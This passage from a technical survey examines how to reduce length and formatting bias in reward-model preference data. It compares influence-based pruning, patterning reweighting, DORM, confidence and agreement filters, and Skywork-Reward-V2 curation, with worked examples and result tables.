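Pruning is a simpler use of the same scores. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, ranked about 8,500 pairs of short summaries by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful, and retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They measured general accuracy rather than any particular bias. Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Removing a larger share did not help more.

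They also tried leaving out $H^{-1}$ and comparing gradients directly, which takes much less computation. This worked about as well as random pruning for finding harmful pairs, though it was better than influence at finding the most helpful ones. $H^{-1}$ therefore seems to matter for finding harmful pairs, which is what debiasing requires. Researchers have to approximate $H^{-1}$ for large models, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the field needs other ways to identify influential samples.

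### Patterning, step by step

Wang and colleagues' method, called patterning, uses a set of slightly different models instead of the gradients and converts the measurements into a weight for every pair. The severe length-only weighting in the previous section was a control for this method.

The researchers start with Gemma 2 9B, trained in the ordinary way on the Skywork pairs. They then continue training, adding random noise at each step and a pull back towards the trained parameters. The noise changes the parameters, while the training loss and the pull keep the model close to the original. Four runs with 100 snapshots each give 400 models that fit the training data in slightly different ways. The researchers record each snapshot's loss on the training pairs and on each split of RM-Bench.

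The effect of a pair $z$ on a test loss $\phi$ is then a covariance across the snapshots:

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big)$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose the snapshots that do unusually well on a certain pair tend to do badly on the Hard split. Giving the pair more weight would favour models like those, so the Hard loss would rise, and $\chi$ is positive. If doing well on the pair goes with doing well on Hard, $\chi$ is negative. There is no matrix of second derivatives to invert, because the spread of the snapshots already reflects which directions are flat.

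The next step is to set a target, which is a list of desired changes in the test losses. For Easy, Normal and Hard, the main target is (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss and lowering the other two. The target raises the Easy loss on the reasoning that a biased model gets some Easy comparisons right only because the correct answer is longer, and would get those wrong if it stopped relying on style. However, a model can also meet this target by learning to prefer short answers.

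There are far more pairs than tests, so many different weightings would produce the same changes. The pseudo-inverse picks the one that alters the weights least, measured by the sum of squared changes. If $\chi$ is the table of effects, with a row for each test and a column for each pair, and $d\mu$ is the target, then

$$\rho = 1 + \alpha s, \qquad s = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\, d\mu$$

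The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The term $(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$ corrects for tests that respond to the same pairs.

A toy example with two tests and three pairs illustrates this. In the first pair, the cat pair, the padded wrong answer is labelled as chosen. In the second, a short correct answer was chosen over a padded wrong one. In the third, the responses are equally long and the label is wrong. Weight added to one pair is taken from the others, so the pairs' effects on each test add up to zero.

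| Pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Score $s$ for target (3, −3) | Weight at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Weight at $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, wrong answer won | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Short, correct answer won | +1 | −2 | +1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong label, equal lengths | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores produce the requested changes. The Easy loss changes by (−2)(−1) + (1)(1) = 3, and the Hard loss by (1)(−1) + (−2)(1) = −3. Patterning moves weight from the pair with the padded winner to the pair with the short winner. It doesn't change the mislabelled pair's weight, because the target concerns only the contrast between Easy and Hard.

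Changing the target to (0, −3), which lowers the Hard loss without changing the Easy loss, gives the same pairs scores of 0, +1 and −1. The mislabelled pair now loses weight, and the padded winner keeps its weight of 1. Without the correction term, both pairs would lose weight, and the Easy loss would rise by half as much as the Hard loss fell.

At the higher strength, the cat pair has a weight of −0.5, so training swaps its labels and uses a weight of 0.5, as in the length-only test. Without the swap, the model could lower the total loss without limit by scoring the rejected response further and further above the chosen one. The swapped pair has the most effect on training while the model still scores the originally chosen response higher, and the effect fades once that ranking reverses. Wang and colleagues describe the swap as a heuristic because it only approximates the formula.

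The last step is to train a new reward model on the weighted pairs, starting again from Gemma 2 9B.

### Results over five training runs

Wang and colleagues tested two main targets. One uses the three losses above. The other uses fifteen, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for chat, code, maths, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous. In each domain, the aim is to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by equal amounts while keeping the Normal loss unchanged.

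| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% | none |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% | 5.3% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% | 18.1% |

The gains on Hard are 14.2 and 10.2 points, each with a standard error of 1.2, and the losses on RewardBench 2 are 1.4 and 4.3 points. The five runs share one set of weights per target, so the standard errors don't include any noise in the weights.

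With the three-loss target, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, almost exactly as much as Hard accuracy rose. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relies less on style. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the model did not get better at recognising correct answers.

The averages also hide large differences between domains. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, level with Easy at 65.5%. In code, the model still scored 73.2% on Easy and 29.4% on Hard, a bias as strong as before. Perhaps few Skywork pairs help the model tell correct code from incorrect code, in which case giving those pairs more weight would have little effect.

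The fifteen-loss target did better in chat by a stricter standard: Hard rose by 12.1 points and Normal by 4.5, while Easy fell by only 2.0. In maths, Hard rose by 22.7 points, but Easy fell by 17.2 and Normal by 1.8. The target also swapped the labels of about 13,500 pairs, which may be why it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

A gentler setting, with a target of (4, −1, −2) and a strength of 100 instead of 250, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Hard rose by 9.2 points and Easy fell by 6.8, while RewardBench 2 fell by only 0.2 points, well within its standard error of 0.6. For a developer who cares about general accuracy, this looks like the best trade-off of the three.

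The three-loss weights partly track length, a link that the length-only test exaggerated. They also correlate weakly with lists and headers, but this correlation almost disappears among pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than 30 words. Patterning with this target therefore acted on length and hardly at all on formatting, although RM-Bench varies both. With the fifteen-loss target, the correlation with length nearly disappears too.

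### How the model came to prefer refusals

The three-loss target greatly reduced accuracy in one domain. RM-Bench includes 157 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. On these prompts, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points. The new model often scored a short refusal above a full, helpful answer.

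Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They searched the responses for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared average weights. Pairs with no refusal had an average weight of 0.99. Pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal had an average of 0.51, which depended strongly on length.

| Length of the chosen answer relative to the rejected refusal | Pairs | Average weight | Labels swapped |
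|---|---|---|---|
| More than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| Up to twice as long | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| No longer | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

In the top row, patterning had reversed about 580 labels, so the new model trained on pairs that labeled a curt refusal as better than a full answer. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs come from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and involve harmless prompts. A real answer to such a prompt is naturally longer than a one-line refusal, so the correlation between length and quality is legitimate here.

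Length explains roughly 60% of the drop in weight, and the rest is specific to refusals. Other pairs whose chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers reset the 2,112 weights, which belonged to fewer than 3% of the pairs, to 1 and trained again. The loss on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the loss on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The debiasing still worked, with a gain of 14.6 points on Hard overall, and the loss on RewardBench 2 did not change. These pairs had therefore caused about two-thirds of the damage.

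The fifteen-loss target avoids nearly all of it without a manual repair, because it includes separate losses for harmless prompts. Easy accuracy on them fell by only 1.7 points. Like balancing length separately for each type of prompt, this approach has the weakness that someone has to think of the type beforehand. RM-Bench happened to contain a domain that exposed the problem, but harm to a kind of prompt that neither benchmark covers would have gone unnoticed.

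### Transfer to other models and cost

Estimating the effects for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another full training run. Ordinary length weights need only a word count and a small regression. This much computation would be easier to justify if developers could reuse the weights, so Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B.

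| Model | Hard, three-loss weights | RewardBench 2, three-loss weights | Hard, fifteen-loss weights | RewardBench 2, fifteen-loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights transfer well within the Gemma 2 family, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them to train a large one. On Llama, neither gain on Hard reaches two standard errors. The weights therefore can't only measure how biased each pair is, because Llama would then have benefited too. The fifteen-loss weights still lower Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points. Swapped labels may hurt any model, while the benefit depends on how a particular family learned its bias.

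Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining. Its best reported gain on Hard is 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench samples to identify the features. Those gains were measured on other reward models, so they don't show which method is better, but they make using 2,000 GPU-hours harder to justify.

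### How much the benchmark results prove

The experiment uses the same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts twice, computing the weights from the losses on them and then measuring the improvement by the accuracies. The target contains only three or fifteen numbers, which limits how closely the weights can fit individual prompts. But each training pair's effect is also measured on those prompts, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Computing the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over.

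RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because its prompts were not used to measure the effects. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge consulting it when they chose the targets and strengths, so the reported losses may be somewhat smaller than they would be on a fresh benchmark.

The theory behind the weights covers only small changes, but at the strengths used here, the formula's target shifts are about as large as the test losses, far beyond the range where a linear approximation should hold. In practice, the researchers used the formula to choose the direction of the change and found a workable size by trial. They also acknowledge that the sampling has no good theoretical guarantee for networks like these.

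The most useful missing comparison is with a well-tuned simple method. Wang and colleagues did not tune the length-only control, and they did not test ordinary importance weights or subsampling on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires measuring each pair's effect.

### Learning weights for general quality

A reward model can also learn the weights while it trains. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to cope with noisy labels and improve general accuracy. Its reward model predicts ratings on twelve attributes instead of learning from a Bradley-Terry loss.

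DORM starts by estimating how informative and how reliable the data is. It runs the reward model several times with random parts switched off and records the variance of the predictions, $u$, and their disagreement with the label, $q$. The starting weight is

$$w_0 = e^{\,u - \gamma q}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. In a check on HelpSteer2, close calls had average values of $u = 0.23$ and $q = 0.34$, while examples with artificial noise had 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, these averages would give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

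Training then alternates between updating the reward model on the weighted data and adjusting the data weights to lower the loss on a separate validation set. The second step includes a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. To save computation, the implementation learns one weight for each of five datasets.

With 3,500 validation examples, the method raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 85.3% to 90.2%. The starting weights alone reached 86.4% and the learned weights alone 89.1%, so most of the gain came from the weights learned on the validation set. The ordinary model also trained on the validation examples, so the comparison is fair. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the method takes about 3.5 hours per epoch instead of 2.4.

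OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter the biases of automated judges, bears on style bias because many of its pairs prefer a short, relevant answer to a long one that misses the point. DORM reduced the dataset's weight from 0.16 to 0.06 during training, and DORM's developers interpret this as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. Patterning, by contrast, gave OffsetBias pairs more weight than average. It gave less to Magpie Ultra, which pairs a tuned model's answer with a raw model's answer that is often garbled. Wang and colleagues found the Magpie Ultra pairs reasonable and generally beneficial, but the pairs helped more on Easy than on Hard.

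Both methods' results for OffsetBias are valid, because each method was optimised for a different test. But a developer who learns weights from an ordinary validation set could discard the pairs that counteract style bias. DORM's evaluation would not have revealed this, because it covers only general accuracy and the quality of trained policies.

One weight per dataset would be too coarse for DORM to reproduce what patterning did, even if a bias test were added to the validation set to change DORM's aim. DORM's five datasets also include WildGuard, which mixes harmful requests, where refusing is right, with harmless ones, where answering is right. The three-loss version of patterning gave the harmful requests an average weight of 0.96 and the harmless ones 0.43, but a single dataset weight can only raise or lower both together.

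## Filtering out pairs decided by style

Patterning takes thousands of GPU-hours to find the pairs that make a reward model rely on style. It takes less compute to look directly for pairs decided by style, meaning pairs whose label is explained by surface features rather than a difference in content. Unlike balancing, this can in principle keep the pairs where a longer answer won because its content was better, but in practice a filter can easily reverse the bias or make it worse.

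### Recognising a style-decided pair

The search starts with a style-only predictor, a model whose only inputs are the surface features of the two responses. The logistic regression from the audit will do, ideally with any features the audit discovered added to it. It should predict only pairs it was not fitted to, because a flexible predictor could otherwise memorise the labels and make every pair look as if it were decided by style. The usual method is to split the dataset into five parts, fit the predictor on four, predict the fifth, and rotate until every pair has a prediction.

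In the 10,000-pair example, a predictor that uses only length meets a 75% confidence threshold on only the 2,000 large-gap pairs, and it predicts 1,600 of them correctly.

A confident and correct prediction doesn't prove that style decided the label. In the padding scenario, the longer response was better in 950 of those 1,600 pairs, and in the information scenario it was better in all of them. So each pair also needs a content check, which compares the two responses on substance. If no program can verify the answers, a script can strip the Markdown, and a person or a language model can then compare the claims in each response.

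The content check must not use the original label or favour a particular style. One way to test for style bias is to run the check on pairs where both answers are known to be correct and equally complete. If it usually rates the longer answer higher, it is still relying on style.

| Result of the content check | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|
| The chosen response is better | Keep it, even if style also predicted the label |
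| No real difference | Drop it or train on it as a tie |
| The rejected response is better | Relabel it, or drop it if the check is unreliable |

The cat pair, with the padded wrong answer labelled as chosen, belongs in the last row.

### Dropping, relabelling or down-weighting

If the two responses are equally good, swapping the labels would only replace one arbitrary preference with another. The model would learn that the plainer response is better. Dropping the pair avoids this. A third option is to count the pair once with each label, at half weight. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes

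$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. Dropping the pair only stops it from teaching a preference for style, while training on it as a tie pushes any existing preference towards zero. This resembles the ties that Moya and colleagues added, but it needs no new text. The risk is that if the check missed a real difference, the model learns to ignore that difference.

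When the check contradicts the label, the choice depends on how reliable the check is. Suppose the label is wrong with probability $e$. If the two scores start out equal, keeping the label moves them in the right direction by an average amount proportional to $1 - 2e$. Dropping the pair gives zero, and relabelling it gives $2e - 1$. This suggests a simple rule for the weight:

| Probability that the label is wrong | Label to use | Weight |
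|---|---|---|
| 10% | Original | 0.8 |
| 30% | Original | 0.4 |
| 50% | Neither | 0 |
| 90% | Swapped | 0.8 |

Relabelling is worthwhile only when the check is right much more often than wrong. The influence scores that Min and colleagues tested do not meet this standard.

### The selection trap

Suppose a developer searches the 10,000-pair example for pairs that the longer response won without being any better, and removes the 3,000 they find. Each removal is justified, but the longer response now wins only 3,080 of the remaining 7,000 pairs, or 44%, so the bias is reversed.

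The mistake was to look for style-decided pairs on only one side. Annotators sometimes pick the shorter of two equally good responses too. Say there are 1,000 such pairs in the dataset, distributed as follows:

| Length gap | No content difference, longer won | No content difference, shorter won | Agreement after removing only the longer-wins pairs | Agreement after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
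| Small | 780 | 620 | 40% | 50% |
| Medium | 1,100 | 300 | 45% | 50% |
| Large | 1,120 | 80 | 55% | 60% |
| All | 3,000 | 1,000 | 44% | 51% |

After the one-sided removal, the shorter response won every remaining pair with equal content. A reward model trained on this data would learn to score shorter responses higher, other things being equal. Removing all 4,000 pairs leaves 6,000, of which the longer response won 51%. The longer response still won 60% of the pairs with large gaps, which may be legitimate because one response in each of those pairs really is better.

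The problem is worse if the developer relies on the style-only predictor alone and removes the pairs it predicted most confidently and correctly. The first 3,000 pairs removed would be all 1,600 large-gap pairs that the longer response won and 1,400 of the medium-gap ones. The overall figure would again be 44%, but the shorter response would win every remaining large-gap pair. With the same average gaps of 20, 100 and 300 tokens, the chosen response would go from 44 tokens longer on average to 25 tokens shorter.

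Swapping a pair's preference labels should not change whether the filter removes it. A rule that removes pairs when style strongly favours one response and the content is equal passes this test, but a rule that removes pairs when style correctly predicted the winner fails because it depends on which response won.

One-sided relabelling reverses the bias even faster than dropping pairs, because each swap removes a win from one side and adds one to the other. Bringing the example to an even split overall would take dropping 2,160 longer-wins pairs, or swapping the labels of only 1,080.

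### Removing the pairs that a reward model finds easy

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested a filter based on a reward model's confidence. They trained models for five epochs and recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, ignoring the first epoch as too noisy. A pair's confidence is the average of these differences, so it is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher on average.

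They then grouped the pairs by confidence and measured agreement with the length heuristic in each group. Agreement rose consistently with confidence. Most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was preferred.

This raised the possibility that a small number of easy pairs were teaching the model to rely on length. To test it, they trained new reward models on about half of each dataset, keeping the low-confidence pairs. (The thresholds printed in the paper contradict each other, but the text describes the training pairs as low-confidence.)

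| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence half | Correlation with length, all pairs | Correlation with length, low-confidence half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Both the correlation and the accuracy fell on all three datasets. On Stack, the filtered model was no more accurate than always picking the longer response, and length balancing did better on both measures. On RLCD, the confidence filter did better than length balancing on both.

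The policies did not improve either. On WebGPT, answers averaged 141 tokens instead of 230 but won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy's answers. The Stack policy also won 44%, with answers almost as long as before, and the RLCD policy won 50%.

The filter avoids the selection trap because it removes pairs the model gets confidently wrong as well as those it gets confidently right. But it doesn't check content, so it removed some pairs that the Stack model had become confident about by learning features other than length, along with the pairs decided by length. Halving the data may also have lowered accuracy by itself.

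The low-confidence pairs also contain a length bias. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the model's confidence on the rest stayed close to zero, much as it had on WebGPT. They suggest that length bias develops when a model can't learn clear features from most of its data. If so, removing the easiest pairs can take away some of the clearest evidence about content.

### Filters that favour style

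Many filters do the opposite and keep the pairs with the largest score differences, on the theory that clear preferences make better training data. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between their two scores, and retrained on those with the largest differences.

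They argue that a single label treats every preference as certain. If 55% of people would prefer one response and 45% the other, the ordinary loss treats the recorded winner as the right answer. The error is smaller for pairs where nearly everyone would agree. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

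The filtered data also gave better policies. GPT-4 compared their answers with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Base model | Win rate, all pairs | Best win rate, filtered pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

Keeping only the pairs with large score differences concentrates the pairs decided by length if those differences mostly follow length, as they did in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. Lin and colleagues, who used this filter, tested for sycophancy and other risky behaviour but not for length bias, and a GPT-4 judge may itself favour longer answers. Performance generally declined when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suspect that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference. A preference for longer answers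 would be one example. Length bias is probably mild in HH-RLHF, because the responses in each pair tend to be similar in length.

Another common filter drops every pair where an existing reward model disagrees with the label. The danger is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward model sides with the longer response in 90% of large-gap pairs, whichever one annotators chose. Of the 1,600 pairs that the longer response won, the filter keeps 1,440. Of the 400 that the shorter one won, it keeps 40. Length-heuristic agreement in this group rises from 80% to 97%. In general, if the reward model sides with the longer response with probability $a$, then

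$$\text{odds after filtering} = \text{odds before filtering} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Even a slight lean of $a = 60\%$ would raise agreement among the small-gap pairs from 52% to 62%. Swapping the labels of the disputed pairs instead of dropping them would make every label match the reward model's choice, so the large-gap group would reach 90% rather than 97%. A real reward model also responds to quality, so the damage is smaller when its preference for length is partly justified.

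Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, applied this filter to five DPO datasets. In four of them, the reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels. Dropping the pairs where the two disagreed raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for every dataset and both base models. The filter was less useful for building a new mixture from all five datasets. Used alone, it gave a Llama policy an average of 51.7, below the 54.0 from the best existing dataset. Adding filters for prompt quality and task type raised the average to 56.0.

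The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following instructions, so these gains don't measure changes in style bias. The reward model's own training data included UltraFeedback, where chosen responses tend to be longer. Djuhera and colleagues compared its score differences with those of a Skywork reward model on two datasets and found broadly similar distributions. But two reward models can share a bias, so this similarity doesn't establish that either one is judging content.

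One of their observations helps with finding pairs decided by style. In a dataset of code, some pairs contain functionally identical programs, and the chosen one merely has extra comments. The reward model gave the two programs in these pairs only slightly different scores. A small score difference can therefore flag a pair for a content check, provided that the reward model doesn't strongly favour the style that separates the two responses. The agreement filter would keep a pair of identical programs if the commented version scored even slightly higher.

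Djuhera and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps only pairs with large score differences, using a newer dataset, HelpSteer3. This filter lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, while the agreement filter raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. The results may differ from Lin and colleagues' because of the dataset or the use of DPO, but they are a reason not to assume that pairs with large score differences are the best ones to keep.

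### Large-scale curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

The strongest results from filtering and relabelling come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and curated them in two stages.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people checked labels under a detailed protocol, using search engines and language models to verify facts and run code. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained one reward model on the language models' labels and another, called the gold model, only on human-checked pairs.

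The second stage was automatic. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or a group of language-model judges. In total, 26 million pairs passed and 14 million did not. The main reward models were trained only on the 26 million. An experimental model was also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels swapped.

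People judged random samples of kept and flipped pairs to check the filter. The researchers repeated the exercise with older reward models as the filter.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 72% | 61% |
| Both 2024 models | 71% | 60% |
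| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and the other new model | 86% | 92% |

When the new filter is used to choose which labels to swap, about 92 of every 100 swaps make the label right and 8 make it wrong. With the older 8-billion-parameter model, 57 would make it right and 43 would make it wrong, so swapping would hardly be worth doing. Adding a second old model didn't help, probably because the two make similar mistakes.

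These figures don't rule out a bias towards style. People like some formatting for its own sake, and the remaining errors could be concentrated in pairs with large length gaps. Reporting agreement separately for flips that favour the longer response and those that favour the shorter one would reveal this.

The resulting reward models did far better on RM-Bench, especially on its Hard split.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
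|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 26 million pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, with flipped pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Hard accuracy rose by 40 points for the same Llama base model, and Easy accuracy also rose, so the model did not overcorrect. But Normal accuracy, where style favours neither answer, rose by 20 points too. In log-odds, the gain was 1.86 on Normal and 1.99 on Hard. Most of the improvement on Hard would therefore be expected if the model had become much better at recognising correct answers, even if style still affected its scores almost as strongly as before. Adding the flipped pairs raised Hard by another 0.81 in log-odds and Normal by only 0.50, which looks more like a reduction in style bias.

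Liu and colleagues' filter relies on agreement between labels, reward models and judges, not on length or formatting, but they suggest how curation could reduce style bias indirectly. In preliminary experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious features such as text format. This makes sense because contradictory labels cancel out what the model could learn about content, and a format that wins slightly more than half the time may be the most consistent pattern left. They describe the finding as under-studied and give no figures for it.

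The amount of data alone explains little of the overall gain. The researchers used an early version of the dataset to compare training on uncurated pairs with training on pairs curated in four different ways. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, first for the seed data and then after eight rounds of adding pairs.

| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
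| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Bad pairs dropped | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Bad pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Bad pairs dropped, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Bad pairs flipped, no human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Dropping bad pairs gave a score 6.8 points higher than keeping everything. Adding 12 million more uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model, while about 290,000 pairs from the curated set were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data does help once it is curated, since the largest gains came when the second stage added millions of curated pairs.

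The table also gives the clearest comparison of relabelling and dropping. Relabelling the bad pairs added four points to the final score with human guidance, but did slightly worse than dropping them in seven of the nine measurements without it. Part of the four-point gain may come from having more pairs, but the extra pairs gave almost no benefit when the labels were less reliable.

None of these comparisons reports the Hard split separately, so they don't show how much of the 40-point gain comes from more data and how much from cleaner labels. The base model also matters, since Qwen3-8B scored 16 points lower on Hard than Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same 26 million pairs.

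## What is lost and what bias remains

Balancing, weighting and filtering all leave a reward model with fewer pairs to learn from, or with less information from the same pairs. How much this harms the model depends more on which pairs are removed than on how many. Bias can also remain afterwards. A reward model can still learn to favour or penalise length from a dataset in which the longer response wins exactly half the time.

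### How few pairs a reward model needs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained reward models on a tenth of each of four datasets. To choose the pairs, they computed how much DPO training had raised a language model's log-probability of each response, and used this increase as an implicit reward. They subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and kept the pairs with the lowest results. They reasoned that a model learns most from pairs whose labels it predicts poorly, because those pairs produce the largest gradients.

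They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and measured accuracy on the original RewardBench.

| Dataset | Pairs | All pairs | Selected 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

The selected tenth always beat a random tenth and came within about two points of the full dataset, but it beat the full dataset only on SHP. The number of pairs is also a poor guide to quality across datasets. The 7,700 selected Skywork pairs produced a better reward model than all 385,000 pairs in SHP.

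The method fails if the subset is too small. With 5% of SHP, about 19,000 pairs, accuracy fell to 62.8%. The ranking uses the signed gap, so it first selects the pairs where the DPO-trained model most strongly prefers the rejected response. Some of those pairs are hard and others are mislabelled, and a very small subset probably contains a higher share of mislabelled pairs.

A nearly opposite rule also works for training policies. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts for which a reward model's preferences between responses vary widely. A policy trained on the top 10% of prompts won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while training on all the data reached a peak of 36.5%. That difference is too small to mean much on a benchmark of 805 prompts, but the policy trained on less data did no worse. Since such different rules both work, the full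 datasets probably contain a lot of redundancy.

### The loss depends on the kind of prompt

The overall scores hide a large loss in one category. These are the Skywork results for each part of RewardBench:

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 86.0% | 68.9% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Selected 10% | 88.0% | 77.9% | 84.5% | 61.4% |
| Random 10% | 86.6% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 63.4% |

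The score on Reasoning, which covers maths and code, fell by 22 points with the selected pairs. The random subset lost 20 points on Reasoning and none on Chat, so the drop comes mainly from having fewer pairs, not from the selection rule. On the other three datasets, the selected subset also scored one to seven points lower on Reasoning than the full data. Telling a correct proof or program from an incorrect one seems to take many more examples than telling a good chat reply from a bad one.

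Balancing also drops pairs at random within each group, so the random subset is the better guide to how much it lowers the score. Cutting the Skywork pairs to a tenth, which is 3.3 halvings, lowered the score by 6.2 points. If each halving has the same effect, balancing the 10,000-pair example, which keeps 78.4% of the pairs, would lower the score by about 0.7 points overall and 2 points on Reasoning. By the same estimate, balancing WebGPT should have lowered scores by well under a point. They fell by three and nine points, which is further evidence that those reward models had lost a shortcut, although they used different data and base models.

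A developer can usually lose a fifth of a large dataset without much harm, as long as the loss isn't concentrated in prompts that need many examples.

### Rare combinations

Balancing on length alone can concentrate the loss in just this way. Take the 2,000 large-gap pairs in the 10,000-pair example, and suppose that they come from explanations and short factual questions as follows:

| | Original | Balanced together | Balanced by prompt type |
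|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, longer won | 1,500 | 375 | 40 |
| Explanation, shorter won | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Factual question, longer won | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Factual question, shorter won | 360 | 360 | 100 |
| All | 2,000 | 800 | 280 |

Balancing all the pairs together drops three-quarters of the pairs that the longer response won, regardless of prompt type. On factual questions, much longer responses already lose most of the time, yet balancing removes 75 of their 100 wins. Those wins are the main evidence that some factual questions deserve a long answer. In the remaining data, the longer response wins 90% of the explanation pairs and 6.5% of the factual pairs, so neither type is balanced.

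Small topics can disappear from the data. If each pair has a 25% chance of being kept, a topic with four pairs has a 32% chance of losing all of them, and a topic with ten has a 6% chance.

An ordinary test set may not reveal the damage, as it didn't in the UltraFeedback experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar.

### Balancing within prompt type

To balance by type, a developer assigns every prompt to a type, then runs the usual algorithm separately on each type. The assignment can come from the source dataset, a classifier or clusters of prompt embeddings. It should depend only on the prompt, because a type defined partly by the responses could encode their length.

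In the example, this keeps all 100 pairs in which a long factual answer won, but only 80 of the 1,540 explanation pairs. Weighting doesn't solve the problem, because the 40 explanation pairs in which the shorter response won would each need a weight of about 19, and the effective sample size of the explanation pairs would drop to about 156.

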